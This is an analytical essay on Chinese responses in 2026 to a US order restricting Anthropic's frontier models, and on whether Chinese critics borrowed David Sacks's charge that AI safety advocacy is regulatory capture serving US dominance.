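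Officials defended the order on grounds of both security and dominance. Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, told the South China Morning Post in July that the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). A Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to ensure America "remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". A Chinese critic could therefore quote American officials on the aim of staying ahead rather than infer it.

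### The first Chinese reports

Much of the early Chinese coverage relayed American reporting. The day after the order, Huxiu carried a Wallstreetcn report, *突发：美国政府下令，Anthropic最先进两款AI全球被限* (2026) ("Breaking: US government orders global limits on Anthropic's two most advanced AI models"). It set out the licence terms and noted that they conflicted with the executive order Trump had just signed. Phoenix's technology channel summarised a Bloomberg article on the US policy reversal. The technology outlet Zhidongxi largely summarised Anthropic's statement, but under a bolder headline, *特朗普出手！Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5全停了，AI专家：中国才是全人类希望* (2026), which quotes an AI expert calling China the hope of all humanity.

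Wallstreetcn followed with a report on foreign workers, Dong Jing's *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测* ("Fable 5's withdrawal prompts speculation that AI regulation is being 'weaponised'"). Dong relayed an estimate that 38% of the researchers who published at top AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degrees in China, and that nearly three-quarters of these now worked in the United States, so an order that shut foreign employees out of their own company's models was of obvious interest to Chinese readers. But the word "weaponised" came from an American debate, and Dong did not argue that the charge was true.

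Li Xi, of the technology outlet Zimu AI, argued in *Fable被关，是因为阿莫迪先迈左脚？* (2026), published on Huxiu on 18 June, that Washington's strongest motive was wounded pride. The title asks whether Fable was shut down because Amodei stepped out with his left foot first, a joke about a government that will find fault with anything. In Li's account, senior officials had telephoned Amodei, disliked his answers and felt that they had lost face. This is a harsh criticism of Washington, but it gives little support to the hegemony reading because it attributes the decision to pique rather than to a plan to keep China down.

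### An irony and a warning on TMTPost

The finance outlet Rongzhong Caijing put more emphasis on the timing in an article TMTPost published on 16 June, *讽刺：Anthropic求监管，第一个被监管“反噬”* ("Irony: Anthropic asked for regulation and was the first to suffer from it"). On 10 June Amodei had published a long essay asking for compulsory regulation. He wanted outside testers to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block or withdraw a model that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. The outlet wrote that regulation did arrive two days later.

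The irony is partly fair, because Anthropic had said that the government should be able to stop unsafe models, then objected when the government stopped one of Anthropic's. But Anthropic had asked for a legal process with technical tests and published standards, and it got a confidential letter without an explanation. Rongzhong Caijing also called the affair the first case of a "safety accident" leading to state controls on a model, which is an overstatement because nobody had reported any harm.

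American critics were making a similar point, accusing Anthropic of helping to bring the ban on itself. According to a Financial Times analysis carried in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), five of every thousand words that Anthropic or Amodei had published in 2026 were about risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times the rate for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

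Besides noting the irony, Rongzhong Caijing listed other people who had warned about AI or asked for regulation, including Altman, Elon Musk, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It argued that "they are doing marketing" is no longer a convincing explanation when competitors, colleagues and respected researchers all say the same thing. It then asked what these people had seen.

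This reply works better against some versions of the capture charge than others. Altman, Musk and Amodei all lead companies that might gain from strict rules, so someone who believes the charge would also expect them to agree. Hinton's and Bengio's support is stronger evidence, because Hinton left Google before campaigning on the dangers and Bengio led an international scientific report on them. It makes it unlikely that companies invented the danger to sell products.

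The outlet also cited evidence that AI was progressing quickly. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The length of task that AI could complete reliably was doubling about every four months, down from seven. Many of these figures came from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and had an interest in looking advanced. They also measure ability more than danger. Rongzhong Caijing used them to argue that government was moving too slowly. Amodei shares that view, but Vance would have rejected it in 2025.

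Other Chinese writers accepted the danger but still worried about the order. On 2 August Huxiu republished a long report from the science magazine 科技导报 (*Science and Technology Review*). Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity in Beijing, told the magazine that jailbreaks could make it easier to carry out attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The magazine thought limits on access might slow the spread of attack techniques, but would bind only users who obeyed the rules and so might leave defenders further behind. It advised China to build its own models and computing power and to improve its safety governance.

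### The order as a means of control

On 26 June, China Daily published the clearest attack on the order itself. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, compared the demand on Anthropic to Cold War tactics and said it showed "Washington's tightening grip on frontier AI technologies". They called the attempt to restrict AI with outdated export controls "both naive and futile".

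Wang and Zhang argue that Washington cited national security as its reason, but that the order revealed an aim of controlling the technology. This is close to calling safety a tool of control, though they are criticizing a rule about who may use a model and do not object to testing models for danger. The terms of the order give them some support, because it restricted users by nationality, which a measure aimed purely at jailbreaks would not have done. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not.

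A more innocent explanation is that officials invoked nationality because it gave them a legal basis to act. Dong's report quotes Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, who called the government's reasoning quite a leap but thought officials had to make it to get Anthropic to take the models down. The government had no licensing law for AI, and Trump had just promised not to create one, so officials used the export rules they had.

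The word "futile" is also a problem for the hegemony reading. Lo (2026) argued in the South China Morning Post article *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that the cut-off would draw the world's attention to China's open-source models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a single supplier. If the order pushed America's allies toward Chinese models, it damaged the dominance it supposedly protected. This does not disprove the intention, since governments often choose policies that defeat their own purpose, but a critic would need evidence of intention other than the results.

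In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (15 June 2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University describe Amodei's proposals as a "strategic instrument" for winning investors' trust and strengthening Anthropic's position. They argue that compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little, because it already does such tests, but would be expensive for start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also point out that Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use. In their view, a framework truly aimed at human safety would ban them everywhere.

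Yao and Guo make a good point about weapons, but their point about costs is weaker because Amodei's tests would apply only above a threshold of computing power that few universities or start-ups reach. Their account of the June order is more about a company that courted the state and then suffered from it than about American hegemony. They conclude that a firm too dependent on state power "may also be caught up in regulatory expansion". In their view, Anthropic used the safety argument for its own ends and then lost control of it to Washington.

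### Yuyuan Tantian's complaint about too little regulation

By the end of August, Yuyuan Tantian was complaining that nobody had restrained Anthropic. Its 30 August commentary, *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"), begins with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. China's industry ministry had warned in July that the tool could send information about users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian added developers' complaints about hidden monitoring and objected to an automatic mode, on by default since 14 August, in which the tool decides which actions need the user's permission.

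Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the American government should have been the firmest guardian of safety but had repeatedly given way. It cited the executive order of 2 June. Officials had cut the period for government access before a model's release from 90 days in an early draft to 30, and had kept stressing that participation was voluntary. Yuyuan Tantian said the government had chosen to loosen controls "in order to maintain technological hegemony".

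The account then asked who gets to define the safety boundary for advanced models. It accused Anthropic of trying to buy that power through lobbying and donations, and said Washington wanted China to accept an order partly defined by American companies. It demanded that governments separate real threats from commercial competition, and jointly test and limit only capabilities that could do serious damage. It also demanded that the United States show, with outside audits, that its rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict its own companies.

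Yuyuan Tantian is right that the executive order was weak, and the demand for equal treatment is reasonable whoever makes it. But the commentary never mentions the export controls of 12 June, with which Washington shut down Anthropic's best models for 18 days. These were the most forceful action any government had taken against the company, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that each of its oversteps went unopposed.

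The commentary also mixes several kinds of *anquan*. Sending data abroad without consent is a privacy and state security issue, while a tool that approves its own actions is closer to what safety researchers call loss of control. Neither has much to do with the jailbreak that worried the Commerce Department.

### What the three responses imply for the hegemony reading

| | Is the danger real? | What Washington got wrong | Is safety a cover for American power? |
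|---|---|---|---|
| TMTPost, 16 June | Yes | It moved too slowly | No, and "marketing" does not explain the warnings |
| Wang and Zhang, 26 June | Not their subject | It restricted who could use the models | Largely, in the case of export controls |
| Yuyuan Tantian, 30 August | Yes, for some capabilities | It left its own companies alone | Yes, when Washington or its companies define safety for others |

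Wang and Zhang's remedy would be for Washington to withdraw controls like the June order. Yuyuan Tantian's would be for Washington to supervise Anthropic more strictly, which might well mean more interventions, though under published rules that also bound American users. These remedies are compatible only if the real complaint is that the rules are unequal, and Yuyuan Tantian says something close to this. Its version of the hegemony reading is therefore easier to test than the one that followed Vance's speech, because one can check whether American safety rules apply to American companies.

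The June order gives a mixed result on that test. It bound an American company, which lost customers around the world, but on paper it restricted only foreigners. The order is weaker evidence than it appears that Washington uses safety to hold China back, since Anthropic had already stopped serving companies under Chinese control. Customers in friendly countries who had come to rely on the models lost more. The order better supports Cai and Wang's 2026 argument that a country which builds on American AI becomes dependent on Washington.

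Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, fears what powerful AI will do to society and sees Anthropic as part of the danger. In September Liu wrote a widely read post about a future in which a few technology companies control the most advanced systems and everyone else has only weak ones. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates Liu's argument that the best AI should be open and cheap because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would share it.

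### Washington's mixed signals in the autumn

The administration wavered in its new concern for safety. On 13 September Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who imagined things that would not happen, and said the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead. The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

Global Times again criticised Washington for neglecting safety. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted Chinese experts who said that anxiety about China was distorting American priorities and that winning a race would not remove the shared risks. The title applies "fearmongering", the word Sacks had used against Anthropic, to American warnings about China. The experts treated the dangers of AI as real, as China Daily had after Vance's speech.

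The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In November he discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Joint limits on dangerous systems are roughly what Yuyuan Tantian had asked for, provided that they bind American companies too. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

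## How far did Chinese criticism in 2026 draw on the American accusation?

Chinese outlets relayed David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic several times in 2026, but the Chinese writers who argued at length that the company uses safety for profit mostly did so without citing him. They could quote other American critics, and they could point to Anthropic's own accusations that Chinese companies had copied its models and its requests that Washington slow China down. The clearest exception is a June analysis from Fudan University, which names Sacks and sets out his charge, though it also cites several other critics.

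### Three tests for borrowing

Borrowing is clearest when a Chinese writer names an American critic and gives that critic's argument. Matching wording is weaker evidence, and it counts only if the phrase is unusual and appears in the Chinese original, because a translator may have supplied it. If nobody in China had made an argument until after an American official did, the official is a likely source for the Chinese writers who then took it up.

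All three tests can mislead. A reporter may name Sacks only to relay what he said, and a columnist may borrow his argument without naming him. A new argument may come from new events or from a different American. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf objects that a handful of AI companies operate without restraint, which is nearly the reverse of Sacks's politics. A Chinese columnist who makes the same points about Anthropic may have read Karpf, Sacks or only the financial news.

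### What Chinese writers had argued before

A competing explanation is that Chinese writers did not need the American accusation, because they had distrusted Western talk of AI safety since 2023. The Global Times commentary of that year and Zhu and Su's paper both treated rule-making as a way for the United States to gain an advantage. Chinese officials were still complaining about exclusion in 2025, when China's delegation to the chemical weapons watchdog OPCW said in a statement, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, that a few countries must not monopolise the development and governance of AI.

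These texts are about states, though, and searches found no Chinese text from 2023 that accused a particular AI company of using safety to win rules against its competitors. As late as October 2025, Lu and Cai described an American policy of minimal regulation and "de-ethicisation", which is hard to reconcile with a safety lab having captured its regulators. The rival explanation therefore accounts well for the claim that Washington wants to hold China back, but less well for the claim that Anthropic does so to protect its revenue.

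Chinese habits of reading American politics may fill some of that gap. Zhang writes in ChinaTalk that political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do, and tend to miss sincere conviction. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul last summer, Zhang explained Amodei's view that democracies should lead in AI to a Chinese man who had worked around the field for years. The man found it too simple to believe and asked whether there was nothing else. Someone who assumes there must be another motive will look for a commercial one, whether or not Sacks has alleged it.

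### June: one newspaper without Sacks and two texts with him

Science and Technology Daily published the earliest 2026 attack on Anthropic's motives considered here on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* replied to a policy paper of 14 May in which Anthropic described two possible futures for 2028. In one, the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules, while in the other the two countries are roughly level. Anthropic preferred the first and recommended tighter chip controls, limits on Chinese access to American models and stronger promotion of American AI abroad.

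The newspaper said the company had three commercial aims: to make itself look superior by belittling Chinese models, to weaken competitors and to sell more overseas. It noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and that its models reportedly cost dozens of times more than DeepSeek's. A company that charges so much more does have reason to fear cheaper competitors. But the article fails all three tests. It names no American critic and does not discuss safety rules. It complains that a company was lobbying for trade restrictions, and the victims it describes are Chinese developers, whereas Sacks had spoken for American start-ups in October 2025.

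Wallstreetcn's short June item clearly draws on the American accusation, since it opens with Sacks's name. The body attributes to him the claim that AI giants play up doom and job losses to hide anticompetitive behaviour, and so brought public hostility and a political reckoning on themselves. The headline, however, ends with a reference to monopoly "under the banner of 'safety'" without attributing it to anyone, which takes the item some way from relaying the accusation toward endorsing it. The use of 垄断, the word for monopoly, is not evidence of borrowing, because Chinese officials had been using it about American technology for years.

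Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published on 17 June, made the most substantial use of Sacks's criticism. Anthropic had warned on 4 June that AI systems might be able to build their own successors within two years, and proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together if they could verify each other's compliance. The paper identifies Sacks as a former White House adviser who had been quarrelling with Jack Clark since 2025. It reports his view that Anthropic compares AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, and wants restrictive rules to suppress cheaper open-source models.

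The Fudan analysts present this as one of many unfriendly reactions. They also quote Sam Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing", Yann LeCun's and Gary Marcus's doubts that AI is close to improving itself, and an industry analyst's question about whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market or slow its competitors. If they borrowed the capture charge, they drew on several sources.

The analysts' own argument is somewhat different. They say Anthropic built a "safety narrative" through its limits on military use, its regular reports on misuse and its policy institute, and that this narrative strengthens its brand. They stress that the company confidentially filed to sell shares on 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, and published its proposal three days after filing. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic had been warning about AI for years, so almost any date for the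 share sale would have fallen close to a warning. The analysts' stronger point is that Anthropic released two advanced models on 9 June and had not promised to slow its own work.

### Sacks's defence of Chinese open models

Chinese companies could have directly used a statement Sacks made in July. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, and the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of distillation, or training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of trade restrictions.

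*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives Sacks's reply, from an episode of the All-In podcast. He argued that an American company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to China. The start-ups Cursor and Thinking Machines had built on an earlier Kimi model in this way. He said officials would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development if they called such models tainted because of unproven accusations. He distinguished taking a model's weights, which he considered theft, from learning from its outputs. He added that AI companies that defend their own right to learn from published writing cannot easily object when others learn from their models' outputs.

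Sacks was defending American users, and his argument would apply equally to an open model from France. But he had publicly disagreed with Bessent and Kratsios and accused Anthropic of wanting to avoid competition. ChinaTechNews, an English-language site, republished the story from the American outlet Benzinga. None of the Chinese-language articles discussed here quotes the story, although two of them defend Chinese open models for some of the same reasons.

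Global Times carried the first of the two, and the state portal China.com.cn republished it on 13 August. In *警惕个别美企为私利扰动全球AI合作* (2026) ("Beware of certain US companies disrupting global AI cooperation for private gain"), the head of Fudan's research base on cyberspace governance describes a loop in which a company calls its competitor a security threat, the government restricts the competitor based on the company's material, and the company then cites the restriction as proof of the threat.

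The op-ed's evidence for the loop also rests on similar wording. American officials spoke of covert "industrial-scale distillation" after Kimi K3 appeared, and Anthropic had used very similar language in February. The phrase is unusual enough to suggest that officials were reading Anthropic's reports, but they may also have had evidence of their own.

The op-ed comes closest to Sacks when its author makes the central argument of the capture charge, that compulsory safety tests may create a barrier because only large companies can afford to comply. But the author cites no American for this, and Yao and Guo, also at Fudan, had said much the same two months earlier. The argument was no longer new in China by August, so a White House official was only one possible source.

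The op-ed's proposed remedies are better than its accusation. It proposes that AI companies disclose their commercial interests when they help shape national security policy, and that independent experts check claims about distillation before governments impose sanctions. Disclosure would give critics better evidence of intent and help Anthropic if it is innocent.

### Amodei's September essay

The dispute grew much larger in September. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who build AI really believe it could kill everyone and that "this is not a marketing stunt". On the 10th Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude.

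Two days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He mentioned in passing that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the leading companies agree on common safety rules, and that governments cooperate across borders. He also asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him.

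Amodei's essay also contained a plan for China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop distillation and protect model weights from theft. He expected these measures to widen America's lead over the next three to five years, so that American companies could slow down without being overtaken and Washington could negotiate a joint slowdown with Beijing.

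The curbs on China can be justified on safety grounds, since nobody is safer if the leading companies slow down and a less careful competitor passes them. But the curbs would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. When the leading companies agree to slow down, those behind them have a chance to catch up, and in 2026 many of the developers closest behind were Chinese. The curbs would hold back the competitors most likely to profit from Anthropic's restraint. A Chinese critic could work this out from the essay alone, without the American accusation.

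### Global Times on Amodei's motives

Global Times collected experts' views on Sunday 13 September and published them just after midnight in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap, capable Chinese open-source models were threatening Anthropic's closed ones, and that Amodei wanted further restrictions on Chinese companies to protect his company's advantage.

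Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that Amodei had put safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests into a single framework. Liu argued that technology companies have strong short-term reasons to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a company that governments regard as "strategic infrastructure" gains political importance, higher barriers around its industry and a higher valuation. Liu nevertheless warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

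Liu's remark about barriers is close to the regulatory-capture charge. Sacks's September post appeared only on Monday, Chinese time, so neither Liu nor Xiao was responding to it, though either could have known his earlier statements. Liu's theory is broader than Sacks's, because it allows that a company could profit from seeming important even if no safety law passed.

The American Global Times quoted by name against Amodei was Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and co-host of the All-In podcast. Palihapitiya had written that Amodei "makes the case to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic, a quotation Global Times took from the BBC. It also cited The Atlantic, which reported that some people regarded the warnings as marketing and others as a ploy by incumbents to control the technology. Global Times clearly borrowed from American critics, including a host of the podcast on which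 Sacks had attacked Anthropic in July, but it used them mainly to support the case its Chinese experts had already made.

Global Times quoted Amodei himself less carefully. He had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which ranks it first among autocracies. The newspaper quoted only the second half of the phrase, which made him seem to rank China first in the world.

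Xiao appears to accept that AI is dangerous but to object to what Amodei wanted to do to China in the name of safety. In June Tsinghua CISS had published a collection of essays, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), in which Xiao argues that the two countries should not neglect safety as a subject for cooperation. In the same collection Sun Chenghao discusses how they could enlarge the "pie" of AI cooperation. The centre had by then held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington.

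### The "tech right" and its Cold War script

A separate Global Times commentary, which Beijing Daily reposted on 13 September, criticises a different target. *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Aiming at China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script") grants that loss of control over AI is a problem for all of humanity, but argues that Amodei's real purpose was to preserve Washington's monopoly on advanced technology and shut China out of AI governance. It compares his plan to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported the argument to foreign readers, translating "Cold War script" as "Cold War playbook".

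The label "tech right", applied to Amodei, is the best evidence in the September coverage against borrowing from Sacks. Xiao had used it in 2025 for the conservative camp to which Sacks belonged. A writer who had closely followed Sacks's attacks on "woke AI" would not have placed Amodei in that camp, although Musk's support for the essay may have encouraged the mistake. The commentary treats American technologists as one bloc serving Washington, as Chinese writers had done since 2023, and a quarrel between them does not help that argument.

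### The Foreign Ministry's remark on fearmongering

On Monday 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry seemed to adopt the term "fear-mongering" from Sacks, who had used it to accuse Anthropic eleven months earlier. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

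Guo's "fearmongering" matches the American wording only in English. In Xinhua's Chinese report, the phrase is 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The agency's Russian version also refers to narratives and threats. Castillo and Chan's Associated Press report also uses "fearmongering", so the word probably came from the ministry's own English translation.

The English report also changes what the remark seems to be about. It says that Guo spoke after executives had called for slower development, which makes him sound as though he was dismissing warnings about AI. The Chinese report includes the journalist's question, which mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. In that exchange, "threat narrative" could easily mean the story that China is a threat. The phrase in Xinhua's Chinese headline, "AI threat narratives", can have either meaning.

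Guo had made a similar appeal against confrontation in July 2025, when he responded to the American AI Action Plan. His later remark is therefore good evidence that the ministry disliked the essay, but it gives almost no reason to think the ministry was drawing on Sacks's accusation.

### Sacks in Chinese translation

Sacks attacked the essay that same Monday. The technology outlet IT Home relayed his post within hours, in *美国总统科技顾问委员会主席炮轰 OpenAI、Anthropic* (2026). The headline said the two companies should not seek "regulatory protection" in the name of slowing down. The article contained a one-sentence introduction and a picture of the post, with no comment from IT Home.

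Bloomberg interviewed Sacks later that day, and Phoenix's technology channel summarised the interview on Tuesday morning. Sacks said companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should slow down on their own if they need to. He felt that by asking for an antitrust exemption in return, they were bargaining with the government. He called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

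This was a better argument than the one he had made in 2025, because he could now point to a specific legal privilege Amodei had requested. Antitrust law discourages competitors from agreeing to produce less, and an exemption written too broadly could cover agreements that have nothing to do with safety. It would still be hard to call the request capture, because Washington had not granted it and companies left out of the agreement might gain from it.

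Phoenix also reported that Sacks thought standards for transparency and audits would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. Its readers would have learned that Anthropic's chief accuser now accepted some of what Anthropic wanted, while IT Home reported only his attack.

Sacks became less convincing as the week went on. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that by Wednesday he was suggesting someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. None of the Chinese articles here repeats that theory.

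### "Safety" as a commercial weapon

The harshest Chinese article of the month was Wang Hanxing's *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic", 2026), published on TMTPost on 18 September. It argues in the author's own voice that Anthropic uses safety to influence policy on open models, damage competitors and win "a moat built by policy".

Wang begins with distillation, which Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of three times in 2026. Anthropic cited 16 million exchanges with Claude in February and nearly 200 million in September, but nobody outside the company had verified these figures. Wang thinks it went to Congress and the press because a court would have demanded evidence. He also finds it hypocritical that Anthropic accuses others of copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. Sacks had made a related point about AI companies' double standards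 in July, but the retort is obvious enough that Wang could have thought of it himself.

The second part concerns open models. In late July, 25 companies and organisations, led by Nvidia, signed a letter defending open-weight models and distillation. OpenAI later added its name, but Anthropic did not. Amodei answered that he had never called for a ban on open models, though he thought developers could not recall a dangerous one after releasing it. Wang regards this as the clever part of the strategy, arguing that Anthropic only has to keep linking open models with danger for policy to turn against them.

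That argument is too flexible, because if asking for a ban and denying any wish for one both count as attacks on open models, nothing Amodei says could count against the charge. Wang's point about money is stronger. He estimates that Anthropic's gross margin, excluding channel payments and training costs, may exceed 80%, and free models of similar quality would put pressure on it. That establishes a motive for opposing open models, but it doesn't settle whether a dangerous model should be freely available.

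Wang does quote an American, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, on the value of distillation. Nvidia benefits when many companies build models because it sells them chips, so Huang has an interest in the matter, as Amodei does. Wang closes with an American precedent. AT&T once barred its customers from connecting a device called the Carterfone to its telephone network, saying that it had to protect the system. In 1968 the federal regulator found that the device did no harm and that the ban was unreasonable. The case fits Wang's argument well, except that the regulator could test the Carterfone before deciding, and Amodei was asking for compulsory tests.

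### Anthropic's draft bill

On 17 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately giving members of Congress a draft law on advanced AI. The next day Huxiu published a detailed analysis, Chen Yuli's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026) ("Behind a secret draft, an AI giant can't hide its ambition"). Because the draft's full text was not public, the article relies on press accounts of it and on the policy framework Anthropic had published in June.

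As Chen describes it, the draft would let the government stop a model only under three conditions:

- The danger is foreseeable and imminent.
- It could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
- It comes from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the leading companies and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order a halt. No other agency could stop a model on its own. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, testing and incident reports.

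Chen complains that no publicly known accident would have met these conditions, and also that newcomers would have to buy an absurdly expensive "ticket". Both can be true, because the government would seldom use its power to stop a model, while companies would pay for evaluations and reports all the time.

The June framework's duties apply only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Chen counts five such companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The spending test makes the framework broader than SB 53, California's law. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending would be exempt from most of SB 53 but covered by the framework. Chen's worry about later entrants is therefore more reasonable than Sacks's complaint about SB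 53 was. Even so, compliance costs of $10 million would be less than 1% of that start-up's research budget, and the smaller companies for which Sacks claimed to speak would have no duties under the framework. Lawfare, an American legal and policy site, notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare companies behind the frontier.

Chen is more persuasive in arguing that the draft suits Anthropic. Google is richer and could more easily pay to comply, but Anthropic's existing procedures match the proposed duties best, so it would have the least to change. Chen also traces the clause about other agencies to the Pentagon's attempt earlier in the year to cut Anthropic off from government business. If that is right, the draft would protect Anthropic from the government at least as much as from start-ups.

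The draft gives critics a text that the company itself wrote, which they lacked in 2025. It is still a proposal, so it can show at most an attempt at capture. Chen does not allege bad faith throughout, and accepts that one law can protect the public, restrain officials and strengthen the leading companies at once. Chen takes the facts from Politico but bases the argument on the draft's clauses, not on Sacks. The following month, Amodei published his own principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

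### What Chinese outlets took and what they left out

| Text | American critic named | Matching words | New argument in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Daily, 10 June | None | No | Partly, since it accuses a company as well as a state |
| Wallstreetcn, June | Sacks | Yes, as a summary of him | No argument of its own |
| Fudan University, 17 June | Sacks, Altman, LeCun, Marcus and others | Yes, with attribution | Partly, on the share sale |
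| Op-ed on China.com.cn, 13 August | None | No | No, Yao and Guo had made it in June |
| Global Times report, 14 September | Palihapitiya | In quotations | Partly, in Liu's remarks on valuation |
| Global Times commentary on the "tech right" | None | No | No |
| Foreign Ministry, 14 September | None | Only in English | No |
| IT Home and Phoenix, 14–15 September | Sacks | Yes, as reports of him | No argument of their own |
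| TMTPost, 18 September | Huang | No | Partly, on profit margins |
| Huxiu, 18 October | None for the main argument | No | Partly, on the draft's clauses |

The Chinese articles that name Sacks mostly add little of their own, and most of the longer arguments don't mention him. The commercial press was more willing to cite him than state media were. These findings rest on only a dozen or so articles, and they would miss writers who borrowed his argument without naming him. Chinese editors had been reading Sacks since at least June, so some of the later writers probably knew his charge. But they could also have learned it from Altman, LeCun or Huang, and the accusations of distillation gave them a grievance that had nothing to do with American start-ups.

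The two outlets that relayed Sacks's comments, Wallstreetcn and Phoenix, left out why he wanted lighter regulation. Neither mentions that he had signed an action plan describing a race for "global dominance", had called himself a "China hawk", or defended Chinese models in July because Americans could profit from them. The omission may not have been deliberate, since both items are short and Bloomberg's interview was about antitrust and product safety. The Fudan analysts came closest to supplying this context. They wrote that the Trump administration prefers light regulation in order to "sustain U.S. technological primacy", and in the next paragraph described Sacks as belonging to circles close to the White House.

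## Does the American accusation support the view that AI safety serves US hegemony?

The American accusation supports this view only a little. Sacks's charge makes it slightly more likely that safety labs want rules for their own benefit. But he belonged to an administration that was dropping safety rules at home and had stopped promoting them abroad. A government that relied on such rules to dominate other countries would be unlikely to do that. Chinese critics can adjust the hegemony view to fit these facts, but only by giving up either the American government's role or the connection with AI safety.

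### The argument step by step

A critic who wanted to combine the American charge with the older Chinese complaint could argue as follows:

1. Safety labs gain from the rules they ask for.
2. The US government promotes those rules abroad.
3. So AI safety serves American dominance.

The accusation doesn't quite support the hegemony view. A lab can gain at the expense of other American companies without making the United States stronger, and the victims Sacks named in October 2025 were American start-ups. A critic would also have to show that the rules burden foreign developers more than American ones. If Washington persuaded Indonesia to admit only models tested by an American-accredited laboratory, a Chinese company would need American approval to sell there, and the argument would work. A California law that makes Anthropic publish its safety framework has no such effect.

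Until January 2025, it was reasonable to say that Washington promoted AI safety rules abroad. The United States and Britain announced the first two government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Cai and Wang cite an October 2024 national security memorandum in which the Biden administration said the United States must lead the world in regulating AI safety. A Chinese critic writing that autumn had grounds to say that Washington wanted to write the rules and saw AI as part of a contest between democracy and authoritarianism.

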